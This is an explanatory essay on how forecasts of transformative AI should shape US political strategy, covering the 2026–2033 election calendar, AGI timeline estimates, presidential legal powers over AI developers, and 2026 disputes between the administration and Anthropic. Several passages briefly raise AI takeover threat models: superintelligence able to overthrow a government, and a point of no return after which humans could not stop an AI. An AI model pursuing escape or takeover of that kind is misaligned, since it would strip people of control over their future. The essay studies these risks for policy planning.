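# Election calendars and short AI timelines: how the date of transformative AI should shape political strategy

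## What are short AI timelines, and which elections fall inside them?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy, security and politics about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The two could arrive years apart, because businesses and governments might be slow to use an AGI, and a system with obvious gaps in ability could still upend the labor market or the balance of military power. Forecasters predict different dates for AGI partly because they define it differently.

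An AI timeline is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. People with short timelines think it is likely within about one or two US presidential terms, which at the end of 2026 means by January 2033, when the term of the president elected in 2028 ends. The March 2025 forum post *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* assumed nearly the same cutoff, with transformative AI arriving before 2033.

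The date matters politically because governments may face critical decisions, meaning choices about advanced AI that are hard to reverse. They might restrict the training of new models, for example by limiting how much computing power developers can build. McGuire reports in *The Coming AI Backlash* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national halt to data center construction until strong regulations are in place. A government might also take control of a developer. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) warned that the United States might have only three years to act, and was willing to go as far as nationalization if necessary. The United States might also agree on limits with China. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) finds a negotiated mutual slowdown quite plausible, and also describes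 a simpler arrangement in which both governments impose safety measures and the laboratories on each side keep lines of communication open.

These decisions would be hard to reverse even though a later government can repeal a law or leave an agreement, because some of their effects would remain. If a government lifts a ban on training, its developers will still have lost years to foreign rivals, and a ban imposed late does not remove the models that already exist. Engineers who quit a nationalized company may not come back when the state sells it. A government that has left one agreement with China will find the next one harder to negotiate. Inaction can be hard to reverse too, because if a government lets a company train a dangerous system, its successor may be unable to undo that choice.

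Most of the argument about elections and AI concerns the United States, mainly because most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are headquartered there. American officials can therefore give those companies orders directly. *Draft Moskovitz*, a forum post urging the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to run for president, lists two existing laws that a president could use without waiting for Congress: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to block exports of AI chips to hostile countries, and the Defense Production Act, to make companies disclose more about their models. Another reason is that many writers on the subject are Americans addressing other Americans, so the small amount written about elections elsewhere is only weak evidence that those elections matter little. France elects a president in 2027, and Britain must hold a general election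 by August 2029.

### The American calendar to January 2033

Americans elect a president every four years. Every two years, they elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, because the Constitution staggers senators' six-year terms. A midterm is the congressional election halfway through a president's term (USAFacts, *Midterm election definition*). The latest took place on 3 November 2026. The Twentieth Amendment ends congressional terms at noon on 3 January (GPO, 2022), so the new Congress sits from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029.

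Because senators serve staggered six-year terms, the 2026 midterm will affect Congress for longer than the two-year House term suggests. The Senate seats regularly up for election were those with terms expiring in January 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Classes of United States Senators*, and the winners of full terms will serve until January 2033. About a third of the Senate is therefore already settled for almost the whole short-timelines period. Another 34 seats come up in November 2028, according to the Senate's calendar on GovInfo, and the remaining third in November 2030.

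The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice (GPO, 2022), a limit that members of Congress don't face. Donald Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so both parties must find a new candidate for 2028. They do it through primaries, in which each party's voters choose among its candidates, one state or group of states at a time. Some states hold caucuses instead, which are local party meetings. The order of the states matters because candidates who do badly in the first few tend to run out of money and drop out, often before most of the country has voted.

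In 2028 the primaries run from January to June. The Democratic National Committee (DNC, 2026) put South Carolina first, on 22 January, followed by Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and, on 29 February, Virginia. Frontloading HQ's *Iowa Republican caucuses remain at the head of the 2028 presidential primary* (2026) reports that Republicans will start in Iowa, then go to New Hampshire, Nevada and South Carolina. Candidates register and announce much earlier, in the spring of the year before the election, and debates begin that summer, according to the federal government's *Overview of the presidential election process*. For 2028, campaigning therefore starts in spring 2027, a few months after the new Congress takes office.

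Party conventions confirm the nominees between July and early September 2028, and the general election is on 7 November. Formally, voters in each state choose electors, who vote for president in December, and Congress counts those votes in early January. The new president is inaugurated on 20 January 2029. The outgoing president keeps every power of the office during the handover, the 74 days between election and inauguration. The new Congress takes office on 3 January, so it overlaps with the outgoing president for the last 17 of those days. The next midterm is on 5 November 2030 and the next presidential election is on 2 November 2032, according to *Election Dates 2026-2032*, a list from the election office of Berks County, Pennsylvania.

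Barring deaths and resignations, these are the people who would make a critical decision at each point:

| Period | President | Most recent congressional election |
|---|---|---|
| Until 3 January 2027 | Donald Trump | November 2024 |
| 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029 | Donald Trump | November 2026 |
| 3 to 20 January 2029 | Donald Trump | November 2028 |
| 20 January 2029 to 3 January 2031 | Winner of the 2028 election | November 2028 |
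| 3 January 2031 to 3 January 2033 | Winner of the 2028 election | November 2030 |
| 3 to 20 January 2033 | Winner of the 2028 election | November 2032 |

Counting from early December 2026, Trump has about 25 months left in office and the next president will have 48. Depending on the forecast for when transformative AI will arrive, the share of the risk that falls in each term could be larger or smaller than its share of the months.

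Some months in office are more useful than others. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted that Congress would have a short period after the midterms in which it could pass a substantial AI law, and that this period would end around late 2027 as candidates began to position themselves for the primaries. Politicians who want to campaign on an issue have a reason to leave it unsettled, and when majorities are thin, a few of them can block a bill. If Leicht is right, the next Congress will have perhaps one year of its two-year term in which it could pass such a law. The prediction dates from early 2026 and the new Congress has yet to meet, so it remains a guess about how politicians will respond to familiar incentives.

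### From forum posts to a campaign theme

The question first got sustained attention in the summer of 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and time. In *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election*, a group of volunteers noted that several leaders of AI companies expected transformative AI before 2030. They concluded that the next president had a good chance of being in office during a decisive period, and they asked readers to help elect Kamala Harris. One commenter replied that heavily politicizing AI safety was among the most harmful things anyone could do to it, and the disagreement continues.

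After Trump won, attention moved to the next race. *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* said that either the 2024 or the 2028 election was probably the most important in human history, and that it was too late to affect the first. It advised people worried about AI to practice on the 2026 midterms, because they did not know who their voters were, which messages worked or how opponents would attack them, and could find out only by running campaigns. *Draft Moskovitz*, written some time after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, suggested that 2028 might be one of the last American elections able to shape AI's long-term course.

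In 2026 discussion of the subject spread beyond the forums to mainstream news outlets. In February the former Republican congressman Jason Chaffetz wrote in a Fox News column, *2028 election will be a referendum on our AI-dominated future*, that AI could be the biggest issue of 2028. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* forecast in May that anti-AI candidates would emerge in both parties. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicted without qualification that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, having been a "total nonfactor" in 2024.

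McGuire relies on two studies that found the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. Eight more doublings before the election would make the best models roughly 250 times as capable. McGuire expects job losses, cyberattacks and government surveillance to affect voters personally along the way, and the resulting pressure to make a policy of almost no federal regulation untenable. The step from capability to votes is weak, because a measure of what models can do does not show how many people will lose their jobs by a given November. McGuire also concedes that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest poll on the country's most important issues.

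The prediction that drew most directly on the midterms came from inside the industry. On 4 November 2026, the day after the vote, OpenAI's newsletter on public policy carried a personal essay by the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, wrote that the number-one issue of the 2028 race is already known to be AI, and that only the form it will take is uncertain. The essay compares 2028 with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt ran for president after industrialization had remade American life and the Depression had discredited the existing order. Roosevelt offered a new social contract, and Lehane thinks a candidate could do the same for AI. The opening is widest among Democrats, whose primary Lehane calls the first truly wide-open one since 1992. (That is hard to square with 2020, when more than twenty Democrats ran.)

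Lehane accepts that defending AI had mostly hurt politicians in 2026. By early October, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers, which had come to stand for high bills, corporate power and the loss of local control. In polling that Lehane cites without naming a pollster, 65% of voters said AI would be important to their choice. Lehane still expects a different mood in 2028, because about half of Americans now use an AI tool several times a week or more, and frequent users are more inclined to trust the technology. The essay recommends a "third path" between people who want no speed limits and people who would leave control to a self-appointed elite.

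Lehane's forecast warrants some caution because he is an executive at a company the next president will regulate, and he did some of the polling himself. His essay reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development, but that figure includes 53% who want stronger safeguards and oversight, and another 24% favor a pause. If all three are shares of the same sample, about three-quarters of voters want either tighter rules or a pause. McGuire, who has no AI company to defend, also rejects both a pause and the present light regulation. Each writer expects the politics of 2028 to favor roughly the policy that writer already prefers.

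Lehane and McGuire's prediction is about salience, which is how much an issue counts when people decide how to vote, as distinct from what they think about it. The forum posts of 2024 and 2025 were about who will hold power at the critical moment, and that concern applies even if AI never becomes a leading issue. A president elected because of grocery prices will still have to decide what to do about an AGI. Salience affects how far campaigners can change the result, and perhaps what candidates promise. Herd adds that candidates will sound cautious about AI in the general election whatever they believe, so the primaries are the place to find out what they actually believe.

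People who want the transition to go well have limited money, staff and political credit, so they face three choices because of the election calendar. The first is which election to work on, and how much. The share of effort that an election deserves, its election weight, depends on who will hold office when critical decisions are made and on how far anyone can change the result. The second is whether to cultivate the incumbents, who hold office now, or the people likely to replace them in January 2029. Betting on incumbents means putting most of the effort into the present government, on the assumption that it will make the critical decisions. The third is whether to back one party, which may bring more influence if it wins, or to hedge across parties by dividing their effort so that they keep some influence whoever wins.

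## Which presidential term is likely to contain the critical decisions?

Several prominent forecasters now expect AGI, or something close to it, before Donald Trump leaves office in January 2029. Others expect it in the 2030s or 2040s. They disagree about both how fast AI will improve and what counts as AGI. Their forecasts don't directly date the critical decisions, because governments may have to make some of them years before AGI exists and others long afterwards.

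### The forecasts in late 2026

One of the shortest detailed AI timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the best human researchers in the world and do without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. This is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

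Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

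They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the trend in how well AI judges which research is worth doing gave July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but much of the agreement comes from using the same company's data and the same METR estimate. The model also failed badly on its last test, and the group describes its explanation of that failure as highly preliminary.

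The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had suggested at the time that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In December 2025, the group published a new model in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to 75% in the summer.

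By spring 2026, forecasts were getting earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In three months, Kokotajlo's estimate had moved from the next president's term into Trump's, so anyone who had based a political strategy on it would have had to redo it for a different president.

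Which term contains the critical decisions depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg defined minimal AGI in the interview as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would therefore follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, mostly in the next president's term.

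Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI in two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His two-to-three-year window runs from the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029, which includes the inauguration.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast released on 27 November, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two differ mainly over what happens when AI improves AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Kokotajlo expects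 each improvement to speed up the next, so that progress accelerates greatly. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks there is too little evidence to be confident. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, falls between them. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

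Recent track records favor the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and 2035. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and people who predict near-term benchmark results well may be worse at predicting when AGI will arrive.

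### Turning a forecast into probabilities for each term

To connect a forecast to presidents, one has to cut it at two dates: 20 January 2029, when Trump leaves office, and 20 January 2033, when the next term ends. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI arrives by date t. The three probabilities are then:

- before 20 January 2029: F(2029)
- in the 2029–2033 term: F(2033) − F(2029)
- later or never: 1 − F(2033)

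Most forecasters publish only one or two numbers, which is too few to estimate the odds for each presidential term. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives three in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten: a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

Neither inauguration is among those dates, so we have to interpolate. Suppose "by 2027" and "by 2034" mean by the end of those years. The probability then rises by 25 points over seven years, or 3.57 points a year if the rise is even. Trump leaves office about 1.05 years after the end of 2027, so F(2029) is 25 + 1.05 × 3.57, or 28.8%. The next term ends four years later, so F(2033) is 25 + 5.05 × 3.57, or 43.0%. That leaves 14% for the 2029–2033 term and 57% for later or never.

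Forecasts can easily be wrong by a year, and a decision can come a year before or after the capability it concerns. Moving the whole curve one year earlier is equivalent to reading the original at January 2030 and January 2034 instead, and moving it one year later is equivalent to reading it at January 2028 and January 2032.

| Version of Alexander's forecast | Before 20 January 2029 | 2029–2033 term | Later or never |
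|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 32% | 14% | 53% |
| As published | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| One year later | 25% | 14% | 61% |

(The top row adds up to 99% because of rounding.) That row can no longer be right for AGI itself, because it puts a quarter of the probability before the end of 2026. It works for decisions that come a year before AGI, since governments would be making some of those now.

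The constant 14% in the middle comes from the interpolation. Alexander's single most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031, which suggests that the probability is concentrated in the next term. Without any assumption about the shape of the curve, the published numbers show only that the chance before January 2029 is between 25% and 50%, that the chance during the next term is at most 25%, and that at least half the probability lies after January 2033.

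Alexander's forecast also needs adjusting for the time since his post. AGI by his definition has not arrived, so any probability he gave to the period between the post and today should be removed, and the rest scaled up to total 100%. If that removes 5 points, the three figures become 25%, 15% and 60%. A larger correction toward earlier dates may also be needed, because Alexander mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's dates, and the group has since brought them forward.

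The group's November forecast puts much more weight on Trump's term. If AI that outperforms top experts has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, it has at least that chance of arriving before January 2029. A one-year delay would move the deadline to the end of 2028, still 20 days before Trump leaves office, but a two-year delay would move much of the probability into the next term.

However, those percentages assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) clarified in August. For example, if the chance of AGI before 2028 is 50% on that assumption, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI past the end of 2027, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. If the government imposed the slowdown, AGI would be less likely to arrive in Trump's term, but the slowdown would itself be a critical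 decision made during that term.

### Decisions that come before AGI, and after it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that the government would need to adopt before AGI exists. In September, he called for developers to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November, he set out principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

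The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

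A rule like this is useful only if it takes effect before AI can do most of the research. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, Congress would have to pass it that year, which is also when Leicht expects Congress to be most able to pass an AI law. If Hassabis is right, Congress might have until 2028. Either way, Trump would sign or veto it, even if AGI arrived under a successor.

The waiting period would probably not change which president is in office when superintelligence arrives. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The longer delay would move superintelligence past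 the January 2029 inauguration only if it would otherwise have arrived after mid-September 2028. Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not delay superintelligence that long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and expects that this will also require an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter.

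An agreement of this kind would depend on choices that governments make well before they sign it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China put almost all AI chips into data centers that each side can inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that one side would need somewhat more than a decade to secretly build a dangerous AI with the missing 1.5%. Chip export rules in 2027 will therefore affect how many chips a later president has to find. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, so a president who wanted to sign in 2029 would benefit if funding for it had started in 2027.

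Other decisions come well after AGI, because businesses take time to adopt it. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance within ten years. On that forecast, even if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, whoever is president in the 2030s would probably face the hardest choices about mass unemployment and who owns the new wealth. Politicians may act sooner, because voters may start worrying about their jobs before they lose them.

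Alexander also estimates when a point of no return will come, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that it will come within three years of AGI and a 50% chance within ten. For it to come under Trump, AGI would have to arrive before January 2029, which has a probability of about 29% on the interpolated figures, and the point of no return would have to follow within about two years. Multiplying 29% by 25% gives a ceiling of about 7%, if the date of AGI and the delay after it are independent. They probably aren't, because AI that speeds up its own development would bring AGI forward and shorten the delay. With the strongest possible link between them, the ceiling would be 25%.

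On these numbers, Trump will probably not be the last president able to act. Kokotajlo, who is far more pessimistic, told Patel that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. That would put the last chance to act in Trump's term or very early in the next.

### Is any single term decisive?

One might object that if the decisions are this spread out, no term is decisive and there is little point in looking for one. *Plan A* is good evidence for this objection. In it, the two governments reach their deal in the late 2020s and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human minds and use those systems to work on safety. Around 2040, once they are confident that AI is safe, they give it the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. The plan needs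 the cooperation of at least three American presidents, and any of them could wreck it. Alexander points to the record of arms control, including the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

This is a strong reason to doubt that one election will settle the future of AI. The winner in 2028 could negotiate an excellent agreement that a successor then abandons.

The objection is weaker as an argument for treating every term alike, because later decisions depend on earlier ones. In *Plan A*, the limits of the 2030s exist only because two governments agreed to them in the 2020s. If nobody reaches a deal and the companies race to superintelligence, there may be no later decisions to make. An early president can therefore lose opportunities for every later president, but cannot guarantee that those presidents will use the opportunities that remain. *Plan A* also describes a hoped-for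 future and stipulates that America makes only good choices. In the future it is meant to avoid, an intelligence explosion takes a year or two. Most of the critical decisions would then fall in one term, or on either side of a single inauguration.

People who agree on the dates can still disagree about when a government should act. Kokotajlo wants the companies to slow down substantially now, while Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. In Erdil's view, a critical decision made in 2027 might be a mistake that a better-informed government would have avoided in 2030.

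The timing is clearest for the rules on AI that builds AI. Several of the forecasts put that capability in 2027 or 2028, so Trump and the incoming Congress will probably either make those rules or miss the chance. An agreement with China could come under Trump or the next president, who would have to carry it out either way. The 2029–2033 term also looks more important when we consider decisions as well as arrival dates. It has only a 14% chance of containing the arrival of AGI, based on Alexander's figures, but the president who serves it will inherit whatever Trump has signed and may be the first to govern with AGI already in use.

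## How much depends on who is president?

The choice of president matters for AI only if presidents have real power over frontier developers and different presidents would use it differently. Congress has not passed a law specifically to regulate frontier models. Presidents therefore rely on laws written for other purposes, some dating from the Korean War, and on the pressure the government can put on companies as a large customer with many ways to retaliate.

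### What a president can do without Congress

While Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, examined whether a president could use existing law to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. Its paper, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concludes that existing law would not allow all of this, but that several laws would allow parts of it.

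LawAI ranks the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the most useful. The act gives the president authority over private industry for national defense, a term that Congress has widened several times. One section allows the government to demand information, and Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety test results. Another section lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits. LawAI thinks such an agreement could include a pause, or a set pace for increasing the size of training runs. The antitrust protection would help developers who want to slow down together, because competitors who jointly hold back a product normally risk an antitrust case.

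The act's strongest powers are in Title I. The government can put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, which it does routinely. It can also make companies accept contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities as the president thinks necessary. In theory, a president could use the allocation power to reserve scarce AI chips for developers that meet safety conditions. But presidents have hardly used that power since the Cold War, and nobody knows how broadly the courts would let them use it.

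Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, shows that the strength of the government's legal case would depend on the exact order. If the Pentagon demanded Anthropic's model Claude without the contract terms that restrict its use, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and the act's broad language slightly favors that argument. If it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safeguards, it would be ordering something the company doesn't make, which the act doesn't clearly allow. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

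Presidents of both parties have stretched the DPA, according to *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a president who wants to rely on them in an emergency needs Congress's support. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave the expiry date as 30 September 2026 and described a House bill that would extend the act by five years. In mid-September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the act would expire in December.

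Export controls are faster. The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology that nobody may send to certain countries without a license. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can require a license for a particular transaction by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without the public notice and comment that new regulations usually require. In August 2022, the department used one to restrict Nvidia's chip exports to China and Russia with immediate effect. LawAI thought the government could in theory use export rules to license models as well as chips, but that developers might object on First Amendment grounds. The rules generally don't cover models that anyone can download.

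The International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches further in some ways. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, a president can block transactions that involve foreign countries or their nationals. For example, a president could require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. However, the act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether an AI model counts. Courts are also wary of presidents who claim broad powers under vague laws. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs for this reason.

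The government can also set conditions on what it buys. LawAI expects courts to uphold an order that puts safety terms in every federal AI contract, and thinks they would probably also uphold a ban on contractors dealing with developers who refuse those terms. A developer can avoid the safety terms by giving up federal business, but under such a ban it would also lose private customers that hold federal contracts. A 2018 law on procurement security also lets an agency exclude a supplier that it considers a risk.

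A president may not need to use any of these powers. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, as observing that a possible legal authority can be enough to get a result through consultation. A company that would probably win in court may still prefer to avoid a year of litigation, especially when the government is a customer that could switch suppliers.

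### What needs a statute

Most of these laws apply when a company sells a product, exports it or supplies it to the government. They have much less effect on what a developer does internally. A company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only to help build the next one hasn't sold or exported anything. This gap is serious because, of the critical decisions, how to regulate AI that builds AI probably has the earliest deadline.

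A president could try to restrict AI development under existing law. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign nationals, and giving them access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) probably counts as an export. The Commerce Department could therefore disrupt a training program by refusing licenses for staff. LawAI also describes using the Defense Production Act to order unlicensed companies to put other work ahead of dangerous models, but calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Neither method would give developers clear rules to follow, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed. Congress would have to pass a law to do that.

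The president probably can't override state AI laws alone either. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that directs agencies to challenge those laws and threatens to withhold internet-access grants from states that keep them. Legal experts cited by Axios said that parts of the order could exceed the agencies' authority and that withholding the grants could conflict with Congress's control of spending.

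Taking over a developer would be harder still. Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. An agreement with China might not need the Senate's approval, because presidents often make international agreements without submitting them as treaties. But Congress would still have to pay for the inspectors and monitoring equipment, and any limit the agreement placed on American companies would need a basis in domestic law.

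Phillips reports that Trump has said existing laws are enough to control dangerous AI, though experts warned that nobody had tested the older laws on frontier models. In 2026 the Trump administration tested two of its other powers.

### Anthropic and the June executive order

The first test began with a contract under which Anthropic agreed to supply the Pentagon on condition that the Pentagon did not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused.

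Hegseth didn't carry out that threat. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. The department had just threatened to force Anthropic to supply the same product, and as Rozenshtein notes, it is hard to argue that a technology is both a security risk and so essential that the government must compel access to it.

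Courts reached different conclusions about the two designations, which were made under different laws. In August a California judge ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the department considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, says the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

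This dispute is good evidence that it matters who holds office. The Pentagon had originally accepted Anthropic's conditions, and no new law or attack forced it to change its mind. A different defense secretary could have kept the contract, or let it lapse and bought from a competitor. Unless a higher court reverses the ruling, the next president will have more power to exclude a developer than Trump had in January.

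The second test came in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and invited company leaders to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. Trump called off the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

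The president signed a weaker version of the May draft executive order on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most capable models before other trusted partners received them. The signed order allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, the National Security Agency tests a model's hacking ability through a classified process and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days, and together they choose the trusted partners who will get the model next. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't establish a 30-day review before public release, although press reports often described it that way. The order sets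 no limit on how long only the trusted partners may have the model, and it doesn't define who they are.

The White House calls the arrangement voluntary. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts it with Biden's "top-down" approach and stresses that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, quotes the relevant clause. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only.

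The think tank's case depends on what happened after the signing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to some trusted American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

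OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it instead launched the model to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It released the model broadly only after the administration approved the launch in July. By early August, officials had reportedly completed the framework that the June order called for, but they didn't publish it.

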